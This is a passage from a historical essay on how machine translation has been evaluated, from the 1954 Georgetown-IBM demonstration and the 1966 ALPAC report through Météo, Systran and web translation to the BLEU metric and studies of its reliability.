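The problem was how the team had chosen the sentences, and complete honesty would not have fixed it. If the people who build a system also choose its test, they can adjust the system until it passes. Success then proves that the system can handle those inputs, but not how often it will succeed on the inputs it later meets. Estimating that requires a test chosen without regard to what the system can do, so sixty correct sentences out of sixty is not evidence of 100% accuracy on other sentences.

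A better test would have been easy to run. A Russian speaker from a rival group could have written 20 new sentences using only words in the dictionary. Some would have followed the chemistry patterns and been translated well, while others would have failed as the one about Vladimir does. The result would have shown, at least roughly, how far the six rules extended beyond the sentences Garvin had in mind.

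The demonstration was real progress in programming, though weak evidence about translation. Earlier work on machine translation had been theory or trials with paper and punched cards, while this program ran on a commercial computer. Sheridan had to decide how to represent letters as numbers, how to store a dictionary on a magnetic drum and how to find a word in it, with almost no earlier work to copy.

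### What followed

Hutchins credits the demonstration with stimulating projects at MIT in 1954 and at Cambridge, Milan and elsewhere in 1955, although some of the researchers had been interested in the subject for years. Two of the MIT researchers founded the journal *Mechanical Translation* because surprise at the newspaper reports had shown how little the groups knew of one another's work.

The strongest reaction came from the Soviet Union. Dimitrij Panov, who directed the Soviet Institute of Scientific Information, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw the system run. His survey of the field that October led the KGB to support research, and by early 1956 his group had a prototype that translated English into Russian. It was also small, with 952 English words, but its dictionary recorded whether a word was a noun, a verb or an adjective, so the group could extend it to new subjects.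 In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) recalled that Soviet authorities had condemned structural linguistics as "bourgeois" until the Georgetown demonstration, then made it a high priority within weeks. He was right that the demonstration raised its priority, though Panov's dates suggest that the change took months.

According to Hutchins, Dostert received no official support for further work at Georgetown until June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. The grant came officially from the National Science Foundation, but the money came from the CIA, whose director, Allen Dulles, was a friend of Dostert's. The grant seemed at the time to be a response to Soviet interest in machine translation, and the demonstration had itself helped to start the Soviet programme. The funding began at about $400,000 over three years and later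 grew by nearly $1.5 million.

With this money Dostert hired more than 20 researchers. They studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then gave them up. By January 1957 four groups at Georgetown were working on different methods in what Dostert called "free competition". One of them, Garvin's, was now analysing grammatical structure. The people with the best access to the 1954 system and the most reason to defend it had decided it was not worth extending.

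One of the new groups was a single researcher, A. F. R. Brown, who worked on French. Brown wrote procedures that could translate one sentence, tried them on another, added whatever was missing and moved on to the next. Each new sentence was a small test of the rules he had already written. Georgetown later adopted his programming techniques for all its systems.

Few outsiders noticed that Georgetown had dropped the earlier method. For years, critics kept attacking the group for using it, and in 1966 the government's reviewers compared Georgetown's newer systems unfavorably with the polished output of 1954.

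## Why did American funding collapse after 1966?

By the mid-1960s the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had been funding machine translation research for about ten years. In October 1963 they asked for outside advice, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to provide it. The chairman was John Pierce, a communications specialist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and the other members came from linguistics, psychology and computing. According to Hutchins (1996), two of them had done machine translation research and become disillusioned with its progress.

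The National Academy of Sciences published the committee's report, *Language and Machines*, in November 1966, and researchers have blamed it for the loss of their funding ever since. Its measurements were mostly good, but its conclusions depended heavily on two choices the committee made before measuring anything.

### A practical standard

The committee first chose to judge machine translation by practical results, because it thought the agencies had mostly been paying for practical reasons. It reasoned that an agency could justify supporting research if the work was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or if it showed a clear promise of soon cutting costs, improving performance or meeting an operational need.

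The committee decided that the government did not need more translation, and described the aim of mechanising it as meeting "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation". English was already the main language of science. The government's Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), which paid specialists to translate at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Studies suggested that scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their field in 200 hours or less. The whole government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the committee was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily on mechanising such a small industry.

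This reasoning took the amount of translation as fixed. One programme paid for translations with foreign currency that the government could not spend at home, and it received requests for five times as many translations as it could supply. The committee did not accept this as evidence of a shortage, arguing that people always want more of anything free. But people would also have asked for more translation if a machine had made it much cheaper or faster.

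### What counted as machine translation

The second choice was how to define machine translation. The committee wrote that it "presumably" meant going from a source text to useful text in another language "without recourse to human translation or editing". By this definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and none was in immediate prospect.

The main evidence was that everyone who tried to produce usable machine translations had ended up post-editing them, which meant having people correct the output. Georgetown had done so in 1962, after eight years of work, and the result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio was translating about 100,000 words of Russian every working day, but it also relied on post-editing. The committee counted the need for post-editing as a failure of machine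 translation and proposed calling the process "human-aided machine translation".

The definition of machine translation was fair to researchers such as Dostert, who had claimed that editing was unnecessary. But it excluded the partnership of machine and post-editor that Bar-Hillel had recommended, however well it worked.

The definition also contained the word "useful", and the committee did not settle who should judge usefulness. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found that 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had regularly used unedited machine translations from Russian over the previous two years. An official there said they were satisfied, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". The translations were no cheaper than human ones, but they arrived much sooner. If the people who ask for a translation decide whether it is useful, Oak Ridge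 had machine translation by ALPAC's own definition. The committee believed that there had been only two attempts to give analysts unedited output, both unsatisfactory.

The committee had reached its verdict early. *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing* (Pierce, 1965), a draft dated 4 May 1965, has the same definition and conclusion, with a note to add recent samples of machine output later. The committee had some evidence by then, since the draft already cited Georgetown's experience and some data on quality, but the samples that many readers would remember played no part in the decision.

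### Carroll's experiment

The government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, so John B. Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee, designed one. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966) compared six English translations of *Machine and Thought*, a Russian book about cybernetics. Human translators produced three of them, and different computer programs produced the other three.

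He picked 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all. Eighteen of the raters were Harvard science students who knew no Russian and had very high scores on a test of verbal ability. The other 18 read Russian well. Each rater saw all 144 sentences in random order, but only one translation of each, so that nobody could use a good version to make sense of a bad one. The raters knew that some of the translations were by machine, but not which.

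The raters first scored each sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, timing themselves with a stopwatch. A 9 meant that the sentence read like ordinary text, a 5 meant that the general idea was clear "only after considerable study", and a 1 meant that it was hopelessly unintelligible. They then read the Russian original, or a careful English version if they knew no Russian, and scored how much this added to what they had understood. This was an indirect measure of fidelity, close to what evaluators now call adequacy. If the original added a lot, the translation had lost or distorted the meaning.

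These are the average intelligibility scores from the students who knew no Russian:

| Translation | Mean score out of 9 |
| --- | --- |
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, dictated quickly | 8.21 |
| Human, dictated quickly by someone else | 7.36 |
| Machine, program B | 5.72 |
| Machine, program A | 5.50 |
| Machine, program C (an early attempt) | 4.73 |

Every human translation was significantly better than every machine translation on all the measures and with both groups of raters. The machine sentences also took about twice as long to read and rate.

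Individual sentences did not always follow the averages. One Russian sentence meant that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. The published human translation was "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton". Students rated it 8.33 for intelligibility, but the original then showed them how much of the meaning it had missed. One program produced "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine". Students rated this lower for intelligibility (7.00), but the original added much less to it, so the program had kept the meaning better than the published translation. The Russian word for automaton can also mean a slot machine, and another program printed "called by the automatic/slot mach. machine", which scored 2.67.

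Carroll's experiment was a far better test than the 1954 demonstration. He had no system to promote, he chose the sentences at random, and the raters did not know which translations they were judging. Its main limitation was that he presented the sentences without context and left out any that contained formulas. A chemist reading a whole paper in his own field could have relied on the equations, the tables and what he already knew. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that the machine translations were worse than the human ones, but weaker evidence about whether a specialist could have used them.

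### The cost of slow reading

ALPAC needed to turn Carroll's results into money. Raw machine output was cheap to produce but slow to read, so the committee calculated the saving on every 1,000 Russian words as follows:

saving = cost of human translation − cost of machine translation − (reader's hourly cost × number of readers × extra reading time in hours)

A JPRS translation of 1,000 words cost $21.60 and raw machine output $7.63, a difference of $13.97. The human translation took 0.08 hours to read, and Carroll's results suggested that the machine version would take twice as long. The committee valued a reader's time at $10 an hour, so each reader of the machine version added 80 cents to its cost. Machine translation therefore saved $13.17 with one reader but lost money with 18. Hutchins rounds the break-even point to 20 readers.

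One agency routinely made 175 copies of about 90% of its translations. If every copy had a reader, machine translation would have lost about $126 on every 1,000 words.

The result is sensitive to the figure for reading time. The committee also cited a study by the American Institutes for Research, in which people reading whole documents in physics and the earth sciences were only 21% slower with raw machine output than with human translations. Using that figure instead of Carroll's raises the break-even point from 17 or 18 readers to about 83. That is still well below 175, but 175 copies need not mean 175 readers, and the committee complained elsewhere that agencies were translating material nobody read. The formula also leaves out comprehension, on which readers of raw output scored 25% to 29% lower in the same study.

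So the argument was strong for widely read documents but weak for a paper that a single scientist wanted quickly. The committee accepted that machines might be cheaper for such papers, but thought there would be too little of this work to justify a computer and its staff. Oak Ridge, however, already had a computer, and translation was a sideline for it.

### Editing and delay

The National Academy of Sciences report relied on a consultants' study of the Air Force service for its data on post-edited translations. Post-edited output cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the Air Force's own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The committee added that JPRS could do the work for less than half the price, apparently because it compared the $36 with JPRS's rate of $16 per 1,000 English words. But an English translation is about a third longer than its Russian original,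 so JPRS charged $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, or 60% of the Air Force's $36. The Air Force figure left out overheads, though, so the true gap was wider.

The machine service was also slow. An average document took 109 days, or 44 if urgent. By the consultants' figures, a contractor needed about 75 days for a typical document of 8,000 words, and JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days. The computer caused little of the delay, and documents waited in a queue at each stage. Most of the money went on post-editing and on assembling the pages with their figures and equations.

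The committee also ran a small experiment. It sent 23 translators one passage to translate and another to post-edit. Eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one put it between "easier" and "the same". The average speed was 8.7 words a minute for both tasks. But the four fastest translators went from 16.3 words a minute when translating to 10.4 when post-editing, while the four slowest went from 5.3 to 8.5.

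This suggests that post-editing would have suited some translators but wasted others' time. The report's main text omits this finding and instead quotes at length a translator who had found that editing took at least as long as translating from scratch. Hutchins fairly describes this as emphasising the negative side of an inconclusive study.

### The critics

In January 1967 a group of government research administrators met in Washington to discuss the damage. *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation* (Titus, 1967) reports that they denied there was a surplus of translators. ALPAC had pointed to 523 people registered with the employment service in Washington, but these included freelancers who could not take full-time jobs, immigrants on visitors' visas and bilingual people whom nobody had tested on technical documents. The Air Force had advertised two posts nationwide and failed to fill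 them.

Titus thought the report's basic weakness was its age, since the Air Force translations it assessed dated from 1964 or earlier. The administrators said the system had improved continually since then, but Titus gives no measurements to support this. The system seems unlikely to have improved enough in two years to close the gap that Carroll found.

The angriest critic was Zbigniew Pankowicz, who directed the Air Force's research on machine translation. Hutchins (1978) quotes him accusing the committee of a "hostile and vindictive attitude" and of deliberately leaving out dissenting views. Pankowicz had a programme to defend, but the report did give little weight to evidence in favour of machine translation.

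Hutchins's later criticisms are more useful because he also accepts much of what the committee found. One is that ALPAC considered only the US government's need to read Russian. It ignored businesses, other languages, and countries that had to translate out of English as well as into it. The committee did this because its sponsors had asked for advice on their own spending, but readers could easily assume its conclusions applied to everyone.

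The 1966 ALPAC report printed passages on space biology from four recent systems, full of untranslated words and unresolved alternatives, and then some sentences from the 1954 Georgetown–IBM demonstration, such as "TNT is produced from coal." The committee invited readers to notice that the older output was more readable. It did say that the 1954 text was "simple, or selected", and argued that such results had been deceptive. Even so, the comparison made it look as if ten years of research had made the machines worse. The 1954 team had fitted its program to its sentences, while the newer systems were translating an article that nobody had prepared them for, and two of the four were still experimental.

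The well-known figure of $20 million spent over ten years rounds up an itemised total of $19.8 million, of which $11.9 million came from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million directly from the CIA. The total includes $59,000 for ALPAC itself and almost $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation. Pierce's draft had said $15 million. Hutchins suspects that as much as two-thirds of the Air Force's share went on computer equipment, and puts the true cost of American research on machine translation nearer $12–13 million. He agrees, however, that even $12 million had bought very little.

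### What the committee recommended

The report advised against funding machine translation in the hope of practical results soon, but it also recommended spending in two areas. Many accounts nevertheless describe it as a recommendation to stop.

One area was computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language, which included "experiments in translation, with machine aids or without". The committee wanted agencies to support this as science and not to judge it by its practical use. In a letter printed at the front of the report, Pierce suggested $2.5–3 million a year, shared among four or five centres, which was more than the agencies had been spending each year on machine translation and all related work. Hutchins's summary of the recommendations omits this one and lists only those in the second area.

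The second area was improving ordinary translation, including better ways to measure quality and better tools for translators. A West German military agency had impressed the committee with a computer that printed a glossary of each document's technical terms, in the order they appeared. In a small trial, translators without these glossaries took 66% longer on average, and those who had them made a third fewer errors. Hutchins says ALPAC was right about the need for such tools, the need for more basic research, and the poor quality of the machine output.

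### What stopped and what continued

Funding had begun to falter before the committee met. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, cut its annual spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $560,000 in 1962. Its spending rose to $2 million in 1964, when its translation service became fully operational, then fell to $680,000 in 1965. Nelson reported that the sponsors had been growing more pessimistic for four or five years.

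Several projects had also closed by then. Those at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Lehmann, who had directed the project at the University of Texas, wrote that the report stopped Georgetown's funding (Lehmann 1989), but the report did not come out until 1966.

The clearest direct effect was at the NSF, where the science information office had dropped all direct support for machine translation by March 1967 and another division had taken over computational linguistics. Titus found that the Army had noticed little effect and that the Air Force had hardly changed its programme, though bad publicity was making it harder for defence officials to justify the work to their superiors. According to *Machine Translation in North America*, IBM's project ended in 1966 and the electronics company Bunker-Ramo's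 ended in 1967. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and Texas until 1975, partly with Air Force money.

The report therefore sped up a decline that was already under way. It also made new projects hard to start, and this effect lasted longer. Hutchins writes that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was almost shameful, and researchers kept quiet about it.

Some critics of the verdict still thought a pause was reasonable. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, says the committee's conclusion was "not strictly justified", because scientists at Oak Ridge and at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, had chosen machine translation when they could have had human translation. But he calls the funding cut timely, because the existing programmes had largely exhausted the methods then available.

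### From a measurement to a verdict

Carroll had shown that three programs of the early 1960s produced much worse English than human translators did. His results and the cost figures supported the practical conclusion that the US government should not rely on those programs for Russian documents with many readers.

The committee went further and wrote that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". That is a forecast, but a comparison made at one time cannot show how fast the machines were improving. The committee relied partly on the opinion of Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT. He agreed that machine translation served no useful purpose without post-editing. He also said he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, though it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the knowledge they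 needed. The committee printed his opinion and conceded that nobody could rule out a sudden success.

The public got a much simpler message. *Science* opened its story on the report by announcing that "plain untransistorized man" had scored a victory over the computer. The National Academy of Sciences printed the report three times in 13 months, and according to Hutchins, the public and most other scientists concluded from it that machine translation was hopeless. The report had not tested this. Carroll had suggested using his scale on later systems to see how nearly they approached human translators, which would have tested it directly.

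## When did machine translation become useful, and who kept paying for it?

In 1970, four years after the ALPAC report, the US Air Force replaced its Russian–English system with Systran, whose developer, Peter Toma, had earlier written programs for the Georgetown project. The Air Force wanted to follow Soviet science and technology. According to Hutchins, the few readers of such translations would accept crude, unrevised output if it came quickly.

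Bar-Hillel had allowed for readers like these in 1960. He wrote that translation of less than high quality was satisfactory in "very many situations", and thought this too obvious to need examples. He left those situations out of the rest of his survey, so his argument against full automation, the best known in the field, did not apply to them.

### Gist and publication

People use a gist translation to find out roughly what a text contains, or whether it deserves a proper translation. An error usually affects one reader, who knows that a machine produced the translation and can ask for a better one. A translation for publication has to stand in for the original, sometimes with legal force, so its errors affect everyone who relies on it.

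Bowker tested this distinction on readers in Canada's French- and English-speaking minority communities. Raw or quickly corrected machine output suited people who wanted information, but communities that wanted translation for cultural reasons needed at least thorough post-editing.

The Commission of the European Communities had both needs. According to Sager (1979), it found in 1976 that demand on its translation service, probably the largest in the world, was rising by about 10% a year. It bought the English–French version of Systran that year and later added most of the Communities' other languages. By 1994 Systran was producing 140,000 pages a year there, while the Commission's own translators produced more than a million. The translators kept responsibility for everything legally binding or meant for publication. The Commission had trouble showing that Systran made them faster, so the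 main beneficiaries were probably people who would otherwise have waited for a translation or gone without.

Machine output could also be good enough to publish if the customer changed the source text. Xerox restricted the vocabulary and sentence structures of its English technical manuals before putting them through Systran. According to Hutchins, this almost eliminated post-editing.

### Canada's weather bulletins

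Canada's Météo system could translate only weather forecasts. The idea came from one of the government translators who did this work by hand. They had 30 minutes for each bulletin, and the work was so repetitive that few stayed longer than six months. Thouin (1982) recounts in *The METEO System* that the government's Translation Bureau hired a University of Montreal group to build the system in 1975, after ten years of publicly funded research. Météo went into daily use in May 1977 and covered the whole country a year later.

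Forecasts suit a machine because they hardly vary. Kittredge (1981), in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada*, explains that almost all their sentences belong to five types and have no tensed verb. A typical sentence, "Rain today ending late this afternoon," names a weather condition and describes how and when it will change. The program looked up every word and tried to fit the sentence into one of its stored patterns. If it found an unknown word or an unfamiliar construction, it sent the whole sentence to a human translator instead of guessing or offering a partial translation.

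According to Thouin, the bureau's weather section had 18,000 words a day to translate. About 11,000 went to Météo, which translated some 80% of those without human help, or half of the section's total output. The computing cost three or four Canadian cents a word. *From the Real World to Real Words* (Langlais, Leplus and colleagues, 2005) reports that later versions translated up to 45,000 words a day.

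The 80% figure measures how much text the program accepted, not how much it translated correctly. In the early years, translators couldn't reread the accepted sentences before they went out. A 1985 check is better evidence of quality. The Translation Bureau compared Météo's translations of 1,257 sentences from a single day with the final, revised versions. Only 11% differed, excluding errors caused by typing mistakes or omissions in the English. Météo thus comfortably met the standard for "good enough", which was that at least 80% of sentences should need no editing.

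The Montreal group then tried aircraft maintenance manuals, where a phrase such as "wing fold logic tree diagram" can be parsed in several ways. Evaluators found that the system translated somewhat more than half of the text, and they rated the quality of that part at 80% of a human first draft. But correcting it took at least twice as long as correcting a human's draft. The total cost was more than 18 cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human translation and revision. The project ended in 1981.

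*"Specialized" Machine Translation* (Chandioux and Grimaila, 1996) describes how Météo needed a separate version for the Atlanta Olympics because American forecasters wrote in a different style. During the Games, its developers kept updating it from the previous days' reports and had to handle one forecaster's repeated misspelling of "tomorrow" as "tommorrow". The system processed 306,000 words, and its developers counted 93.2% of the translations as near perfect. Bilingual meteorologists corrected the rest.

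### Japan and Eurotra

In Japan, much of the money came from computer manufacturers. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Sharp and Toshiba all developed translation software in the 1980s, mainly between Japanese and English. The government also had reasons to be interested. Kubota's *Japan* (1989), written for the trade ministry, described the Japanese language as a barrier to communication with other countries. Many of the commercial systems made little or no attempt to resolve ambiguous words. People simplified the text beforehand and corrected the output afterwards, so a system only had to produce a draft worth correcting.

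The state also paid for translation directly. Makoto Nagao's group at Kyoto University had built a research system called Mu, and from 1986 developers adapted it for Japan's national centre for scientific information. In January 1991 the centre began using machine translation to put Japanese abstracts into English, according to Nagao (1993).

By then the Japanese had responded to the American ALPAC report. At a forum in Oiso in April 1989, makers and users of translation systems discussed how the report looked after 23 years. Nagao (1989) reported that recent developments had radically changed how people judged machine translation. JEIDA, the electronics industry's association, published a full reply, *A Japanese View of Machine Translation* (1989), whose subtitle called for "harmonization of humans and computers". The Japanese made this partnership their goal, whereas ALPAC had counted the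 need for human editing as a failure.

They also disagreed about demand. ALPAC had seen no need for more translation. JEIDA, whose members sold machine translation software and so had reason to give a high estimate, put Japan's potential market for machine translation at between 100 billion and a trillion words a year, worth several billion dollars.

The European Communities also had a more ambitious project, Eurotra, to translate between all their official languages. The Council of Ministers approved it in 1982 with a budget of 16 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro, and member states were to add about 10 million. When Spain and Portugal joined, the number of languages rose from seven to nine and the number of translation directions from 42 to 72. Eurotra was designed to work without human help during translation.

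By the end of the decade, Eurotra had no prospect of a working system. Rolling (1997), looking back on the Commission's choices, called the adaptation of Systran highly successful and said that Eurotra, despite costing more, had never produced even an experimental system that anyone could evaluate. That is a little harsh, because the project did achieve its secondary aim of training researchers across Europe. A Danish group also used Eurotra's results to build PaTrans, the project's most practical product, which translated only patents.

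### Free translation on the web

In 1997 the search engine AltaVista began offering free translation between English and a few other languages under the name Babel Fish. The software was Systran, a descendant of the program the Air Force had installed 27 years earlier. Its developers had improved it a great deal, but the larger change was that anyone with an internet connection could now use it.

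People wanted to read web pages and messages that nobody would have paid a person to translate. Hutchins judged that the translations were often poor, especially for colloquial writing, but that users seemed to find them widely acceptable. Google Translate followed in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010. At least at first, most of this translation probably didn't take work from translators.

### Errors that read well

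In the late 1950s, some researchers wanted smooth, complete translations that would be right about "95%" of the time, with the program choosing the most frequent meaning whenever it could not determine the right one. Bar-Hillel objected that this would be low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise". Readers would have few clues that a sentence was wrong and might act on the error. He preferred output that showed where the meaning was uncertain, for instance by listing several possible meanings for a post-editor to choose from.

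Météo's designers had followed much the same principle by rejecting any sentence the program could not fully analyse. When the weather turned dangerous, forecasters dropped their usual telegraphic style and wrote sentences like "Persons in or near this area should be on the lookout". Météo rejected these because they contained a tensed verb, with the useful side effect that a human translated the messages in which a mistake could do most harm. But human translation takes time, and the weather service has since looked to automation for its alerts. CanadaBuys' *Request for Information*, a notice to possible suppliers, gives a limit of two minutes for 90% of the most urgent ones.

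General web translators, by contrast, return a fluent sentence for almost any input. In October 2017 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police had arrested a Palestinian building worker over a Facebook post. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the Arabic for "good morning", which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". The Hebrew was fluent, so nothing in it suggested an error. The police treated this gist translation as evidence, and no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. They released him after several hours.

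### Translators' work and pay

Free translation eventually affected professional translators too. The most careful estimate comes from Llanos-Paredes and Frey, who compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010. Translator employment did worse in places where people took up Google Translate more. Because those places might differ in other ways, Llanos-Paredes and Frey also used an instrumental variable, something that influences the use of Google Translate but should affect translators' jobs only through that use. The relationship held up in this analysis and in placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

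Frey estimates that machine translation led to about 28,000 fewer new jobs for translators and interpreters between 2010 and 2023. This describes slower growth, not dismissals. The American translation industry's revenue rose from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021. Frey's study relies on local interest in Google Translate, which is only a rough measure of the competition local translators face, because they often work for clients elsewhere.

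More recent figures are worse. In June 2026 the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported that translators' share of American employment had fallen almost 20% from its peak, and that their typical wages were consistently below the national average for the first time. These figures cover only employees. Freelancers have probably fared worse, since the number of new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, cites a study that found freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after the release, but warns that online marketplaces are only a small part of the labour market.

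Many agencies now pay freelancers to post-edit machine output instead of translating from scratch. A Czech subtitler told the Financial Times that one big agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Another translator said that agencies in her field had halved their rates per word. The lower rates make sense only if editing is much faster than translating. Several translators disputed that it is, and one who works between Chinese and English said thorough checking was two or three times harder. Many experienced translators refuse such work, which leaves it to less skilled people. Buyers may then get a worse check on output whose errors are hard to see.

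The damage is uneven. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a splitting market, in which cheaper work is under threat while clients at the top still want skilled translators. Figures from China are also mixed. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗*, quotes the head of a Beijing translation school on an industry report from the same year, which found that companies delivered nearly 30% of translation jobs by machine alone and about 40% with post-editing. The industry's output shrank in 2025, though the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation, and the number of people working in translation was still growing by 0.9% a year.

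None of these changes coincides with Microsoft's claim of human parity in 2018. An OECD study, *Not lost in translation*, tracked online job advertisements for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019, a period that includes both the arrival of neural translation and the parity claim. A summary by the labour-market data company Lightcast, *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, reports that AI had not reduced demand. In the United States, growth in translators' jobs had already slowed almost to a stop around 2010, when phones began to offer free translation that was still plainly worse than a professional's. The number of translators began to fall markedly only in about 2021.

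Price, access, the kind of text and the consequences of a mistake explain this timing better than quality alone. Using human parity to date machine translation's effect on American translators' jobs would have put the slowdown about eight years too late and the decline three years too early. It would have put the use of machine translation for Canadian weather forecasts four decades too late.

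## How did an automatic score become the measure of progress?

In the early 1990s, DARPA funded three translation systems that had little in common. IBM's Candide used statistics to translate French. Pangloss, built by a group of universities, translated Spanish using grammars and stored knowledge about the world. Dragon Systems' Lingstat drafted translations from Japanese for a human to finish. A fair comparison had to rest on the systems' output alone. *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation* (White, 1995) describes how DARPA's methods for this developed over four rounds of testing.

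The first evaluation methods were slow or unsound. In one, professional translators translated English financial news into the other languages, the systems translated it back, and readers answered multiple-choice questions about the result. If a translator had changed the meaning, the system lost marks. In another, a panel of professional translators graded the output on a scale meant for human translations, but the panel had to meet for a week or more and reach a consensus.

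DARPA then settled on separate ratings for adequacy and fluency, much as Carroll had done in the 1960s. The judges needed to know only English, because they rated adequacy from 1 to 5 by comparing each piece of output with a professional translation, and fluency by reading the output on its own. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) explains that the tests changed as the evaluators discovered which properties were worth measuring.

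When DARPA tested Candide and Systran in 1993, each system led on one of two ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, Candide scored 0.58 for fluency and Systran scored 0.54, but Systran led on adequacy by 0.74 to 0.67. Anyone who wanted a single winner had to decide how to weigh clumsy sentences against lost facts.

Judging of this kind is still slow. Kocmi and colleagues report that annotators in the 2025 WMT contest made 7,220 judgements to compare 18 systems and a human translation from English into Estonian. At an average of 90 seconds each, that is about 180 hours for one language pair. A research group that changes its program every day can't wait that long for results.

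### How BLEU works

BLEU is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed the score as a stand-in for skilled judges when researchers needed quick or frequent results.

The calculation requires only the output and at least one reference translation.

1. For word sequences of each length from one to four, count how many in the output also occur in the reference, and divide by the number in the output. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄.
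2. Clip the counts, so that no sequence earns more matches than it has occurrences in the reference. Otherwise an output that consisted of "the" eight times over would get a perfect p₁.
3. Take the geometric mean of the precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. Long matches are much rarer than short ones, and in an ordinary average p₁ would swamp the rest.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty (BP), because a system could otherwise score well by printing only the few words it was likeliest to get right. If the output has *c* words and the reference *r*, the penalty is 1 when *c* is at least *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* is smaller.

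The whole formula is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Scores run from 0 to 1, though researchers usually multiply them by 100 and speak of "points".

Suppose the reference translation is "the patient must not take the drug before surgery". One system omits "not" and produces "the patient must take the drug before surgery". Another produces "before the operation the patient may not take this medicine", which is correct.

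| | Output without "not" | Correct paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single words (p₁) | 8/8 | 6/10 |
| Two-word sequences (p₂) | 6/7 | 2/9 |
| Three-word sequences (p₃) | 4/6 | 0/8 |
| Four-word sequences (p₄) | 2/5 | 0/7 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.88 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0 |

The dangerous output, which leaves out "not", matches the reference except in the sequences that span the gap. The paraphrase shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Researchers often avoid such zeros by "smoothing". Adding one to the top and bottom of each fraction from p₂ onwards raises the paraphrase's score to 0.22, but it also raises the score of the output without "not" to 0.66. Word order can also go badly wrong without lowering the score. "Take the drug before surgery the patient must" has the same counts as the output without "not", so it also scores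 0.61 before smoothing.

IBM's researchers intended BLEU for whole test sets, not single sentences. They pooled the counts across all the sentences, where lucky and unlucky matches partly cancel out, and they allowed several references. A second reference containing "operation" and "medicine" would have raised the paraphrase's score. But pooling doesn't solve the problem of the missing "not", because in a test of several hundred sentences, one dropped word hardly changes the score, whichever word it is.

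### The case for BLEU

The original evidence for BLEU came from about 500 sentences of Chinese news that three commercial systems and two human translators had translated into English. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rated a sample of the translations on a five-point scale. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

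These impressive figures come from only five data points, three for machines and two for human translators. The machines' BLEU scores were between 0.05 and 0.09, while the humans scored 0.19 and 0.26. Any score that put the humans well above the machines would have correlated strongly with the ratings, even if it was poor at telling the machines apart.

BLEU spread quickly because it let a group test an idea overnight and let groups on different continents compare their systems on the same texts without hiring anyone. In 2003 Franz Och of the University of Southern California showed how to set the internal weights of a statistical system to maximize its BLEU score. Other groups adopted the method, so within about a year of BLEU's publication, researchers were using it to train their systems as well as test them.

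### Four studies of BLEU's reliability

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) describes a 2005 US government evaluation of Arabic–English translation. Human judges ranked one of the seven entries first, but it came sixth on BLEU. Callison-Burch had worked on that entry, and English speakers had helped produce it by choosing between alternative phrases and correcting the result. The other six were statistical systems of similar design, and their developers had tuned most of them to raise their BLEU scores. With the human-assisted entry included, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings and almost none of the variation in fluency ratings.

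Callison-Burch and colleagues also compared the rule-based Systran with two statistical systems on debates from the European Parliament. Systran's BLEU score was far lower than its human ratings warranted. They concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of the same type, but not for comparing different approaches, which is much of what a funder would want to use it for.

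The high correlations that researchers quoted in BLEU's favour also depended on which systems they had included. If human judges give four systems 70, 71, 72 and 73, and a metric gives the same systems 30, 32, 29 and 31, the correlation is zero. Adding a much worse fifth system, with 40 from the judges and 10 from the metric, raises the correlation to 0.99. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found such outliers in the WMT results that researchers had been using to check metrics, and showed that the correlations could fall sharply without them. They also found that when two systems differed by only a point or two of BLEU, a typical advance for a research paper, human judges confirmed the difference only about half the time.

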